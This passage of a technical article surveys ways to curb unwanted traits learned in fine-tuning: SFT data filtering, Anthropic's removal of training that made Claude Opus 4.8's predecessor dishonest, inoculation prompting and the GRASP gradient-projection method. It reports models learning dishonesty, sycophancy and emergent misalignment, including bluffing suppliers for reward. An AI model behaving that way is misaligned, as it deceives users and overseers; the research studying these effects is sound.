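| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The last row is a good argument for keeping source labels, since they gave a perfect filter with no extra work. The results in the rows above it are less reassuring because the probe left 1,417 examples of bad advice in the data and the test used only ordinary questions. Earlier experiments showed that a model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

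These results seem to contradict the Tülu 3 experiments, in which removing examples did reduce the false denials and the phrase "I hope it is correct". This may be because Rosser and Lee studied broad habits of assistants, whereas the Tülu 3 behaviours were narrow. That fits the liberal answers and the both-sides framing, which appeared even after training on coding problems alone. But it doesn't fit bold text or the remark about feelings, which are about as narrow as the closing phrase in Tülu 3, and refusal is fairly broad.

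The model's behaviour before SFT explains more. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through a 100-billion-token training stage that includes instructions, reasoning and Tülu 3's own data, so deleting examples from the SFT set removes only the most recent examples of a behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started the pre-SFT model's reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, it already showed several of the behaviours about as often as the fine-tuned model did. Starting with "Okay" did not make it refuse more. In Tülu 3, by contrast, models trained without the closing phrase never used it, so models could have learned it only from SFT.

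Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings, when training started from an even earlier version of Olmo 3 that had seen none of those 100 billion tokens. This improvement supports the explanation but is too small to make it complete. SFT itself also seems to have taught the remark to the later version, where filtering failed.

The small sample is another reason for caution. The reduced model gave a usable assistant's answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the published Olmo 3, so the training mostly taught it to act as an assistant at all. Removing any data, at random or not, slows that learning and makes all the behaviours rarer together. A 1 per cent sample of Tülu 3 would also contain only two or three of CoCoNot's 250 invention questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about links that a few hundred examples teach in a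 full run. The experiment also did not measure whether a behaviour depends on a cue. Deleting bold markers might change which prompts produce bold text without changing the overall rate.

A team can avoid an unnecessary retraining run by first testing the model from before SFT. If that model already shows the behaviour when prompted to act as an assistant, filtering the SFT data probably won't help much. Adding examples of the desired behaviour is then more likely to work, because they give the model something new to learn.

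### Leaving out a whole component

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, describes the more drastic step of removing training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which the previous model, Opus 4.7, had received. The company says it found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

Andon Labs, an outside tester, then ran Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

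| Final balance | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

The loss was 73 per cent at one effort setting and 27 per cent at the other, so its exact size is uncertain. Anthropic is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

This may not be a case of confounding. The system card does not describe the examples or explain how Anthropic traced the dishonesty to them. It refers to "training environments", which suggests reinforcement learning rather than a dataset of responses. A model rewarded for earning more by bluffing suppliers would learn dishonesty directly, without a third variable. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the removal. Opus 4.8 also became more honest about its own coding work, and the removal may or may not have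 contributed.

Even so, the case shows what is lost when a component is left out, and the same would apply to a source in an SFT mixture. Dropping NuminaMath would eliminate the link between LaTeX and sympy, but it would also remove 64,000 competition problems. Dropping a whole source is reasonable when the harm is serious and nobody knows which part of the source causes it, or when there is no time to find out before release.

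### Naming the pattern during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and leaves the responses as they are. Each training prompt includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Users' prompts after training do not include this instruction. If the instruction already makes the model likely to behave that way, the training examples contain little new information about the behaviour, so training should have less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

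The experiment that most closely resembles a mixture with a surface cue used restaurant reviews. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate a review's sentiment from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned. The researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on the word "ambiance" would perform badly.

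They then added an instruction to the training prompts stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Over at least ten training runs, the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the skewed data. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones. Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, which indicates that the instruction's content matters, not only its presence. The method also helped in a second version of the experiment, where food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list topics.

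A team can choose an instruction before training by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In the review experiment, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the instruction later worked. In three other experiments the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69, and the check failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions at all. It can also fail when the model refuses the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often had no effect on the original model, possibly because it refused, until the researchers tried ten rewordings and chose one that asked for a "villainous and wicked advisor".

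For Tülu 3's mathematics data, developers could add a simple instruction such as "Solve this with sympy" to the NuminaMath prompts whose answers use sympy. The instruction would then predict the code better than the LaTeX does. The model would also learn to use sympy when a user asks for it. Nobody appears to have tried this on a full mixture, and developers would need to know about the pattern already.

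Part of the benefit may depend little on what the instruction asks for, since even irrelevant training prompts can suppress a trait. They suppress wanted traits too. In one experiment in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, the training data were in French, which was wanted, and playful, which was not. Training with a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits in ordinary use. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In most of the other experiments, however, rewording also restored much of the unwanted trait.

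The prompt's content still has some effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and instructions that name the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. The strongest instruction lowered it from about 7 per cent to at most 0.3 per cent.

Results on sycophancy are weaker. Wichers and colleagues reduced a model's tendency to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it far less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task to rule out shortcuts, and the trained models rarely both rejected the false claim and gave the right answer. Training a model not to agree does not by itself teach it to correct people, so the mixture also needs examples of corrections.

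Dymkiewicz and colleagues combine the two repairs. They leave the instruction off the small set of examples that lack the unwanted trait, give those examples a variety of other prompts, and repeat them more often. All other examples keep the instruction. In all six experiments, this reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did when prompts didn't ask for it, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same examples with the instruction left on helped less, so the difference in prompts matters as well as the repetition.

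Mistakenly putting examples with the unwanted trait in the clean group made the trait considerably more common, while mistakenly leaving clean examples in the other group did little damage. A team should therefore label an example clean only when it is sure. Anyone who asks for the unwanted behaviour can also still get it, just as models trained under an "evil assistant" prompt misbehave when given that prompt again. Replacing some of the bad responses under the instruction with good ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

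### Blocking one direction of change

All the repairs so far require someone to know what is wrong. GRASP, the method by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, does not. It looks for an unwanted trait in the way that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, and record the total change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to split each $\Delta W$ into separate directions of change, ordered by size. Keep the largest, which consists of an input pattern $v$ and an output pattern $u$.
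3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient $g$ that points in the saved direction:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top.$$

The method stops fine-tuning from adding to what the original model represents in this direction. It leaves intact what is already there, which the model may need for legitimate purposes.

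The largest direction is the unwanted trait only under three assumptions. The trait must push the weights the same way in every example, as a shared persona might. The task must be varied, so that its own effect is spread over many directions. And the trait must surprise the original model enough to cause larger changes than the task does. Let $a$ be the average strength of the trait's push, $m$ the strength of the task's average push, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. If $u_*$ and $v_*$ are the trait's true patterns, then

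$$|u^\top u_*|\,|v^\top v_*| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 means that GRASP has found the trait exactly. If the trait's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 25 directions, the value is at least 0.9, apart from $\varepsilon$. With a task that uses a single direction, the guarantee drops to 0.5.

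The decomposition allows a partial check. If one trait dominates, the largest singular value should be much larger than the second. On average, it was 2.3 times as large in the medical experiment below and 2.8 times as large in the political one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise against relying on the theorem when there is no clear gap. However, a gap does not identify the direction, and a simple task could also produce a gap.

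| Fine-tuning data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers, coherent ones only | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers, coherent ones only | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

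The code score is the percentage of completions with a vulnerability, which the dataset trains the model to write. The other two task scores run from 0 to 5. On the code task, GRASP also beat earlier methods that need labelled examples of the trait. But GRASP reached its code score of 92.3 after three passes through the data, while ordinary fine-tuning used about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2.

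Before fine-tuning, the model had a 0.34 probability of giving a right-leaning answer and scored 1.69 on the content of its financial advice. GRASP removed a little over half of the political drift caused by fine-tuning, and the GRASP model gave better financial advice than the ordinary fine-tuned model. But both gave worse advice than the original model, so a developer who wanted good financial advice would have done better not to train on these posts at all.

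Each of these datasets had one purpose, and the first two also had one persona throughout. A mixture breaks the first assumption, because a link between LaTeX and sympy comes from the contrast between sources and need not push the weights the same way in every example. The largest direction in an SFT run on a base model may well be the shift towards acting as an assistant, which is surprising to the model but is what the developers want, so blocking it would be a mistake. Applying GRASP to one source at a time avoids that problem but misses associations that arise from pooling, since no single source contains them. The method is therefore better suited to cleaning up a suspect source before it enters the mixture, when the worry is a persona or slant that all its examples share.
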